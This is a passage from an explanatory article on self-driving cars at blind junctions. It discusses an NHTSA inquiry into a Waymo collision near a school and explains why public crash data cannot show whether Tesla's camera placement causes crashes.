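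The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened its own investigation five days later. In its *ODI Resume* (2026), NHTSA mentions a crossing guard, other children and double-parked vehicles nearby, and asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. That is the right question, because no sensor on the car had a direct view of the girl until she began to emerge, and until then the software could control only how fast the car passed the queue.

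These four collisions show that ranging sensors don't solve the problem of hidden road users. We can't work out from the collisions how often Waymo's cars fail at blind junctions, because nobody has counted how many junctions the cars got through safely.

### Why the data can't isolate camera placement

To show that Tesla's camera positions cause crashes, an investigator would need to know how far the bumper was past the obstruction, how much road each camera could see, when the other vehicle first appeared in the video and when the car committed to entering the junction. Public crash reports seldom contain any of this. Even reports that mention an obstruction don't record how many times the same software handled a similar one without trouble.

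Companies can record when something blocks a car's view. Apple's 2023 report to California on its test cars, cited in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, describes 11 occasions when an obstruction blocked the sensors' view and the safety driver had to take over. Such a list identifies junctions to study, but calculating a rate also requires the number of similar junctions the cars drove through.

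Comparing Tesla with Waymo doesn't isolate the effect of the cameras either, because the companies differ in many other ways. Supervising drivers can also brake before a bad view leads to a crash, so camera placement could be a weakness that hardly appears in Tesla's crash data.

Tesla probably already has data that could help show whether camera position affects performance at blind junctions. It uses much the same software in several models, and the distance from the bumper to the B-pillar camera varies with the length of the nose. If longer-nosed models need more interventions than shorter-nosed ones at stop signs where parked vehicles block the view, but no more at open stop signs, the camera's position would be the likely cause.
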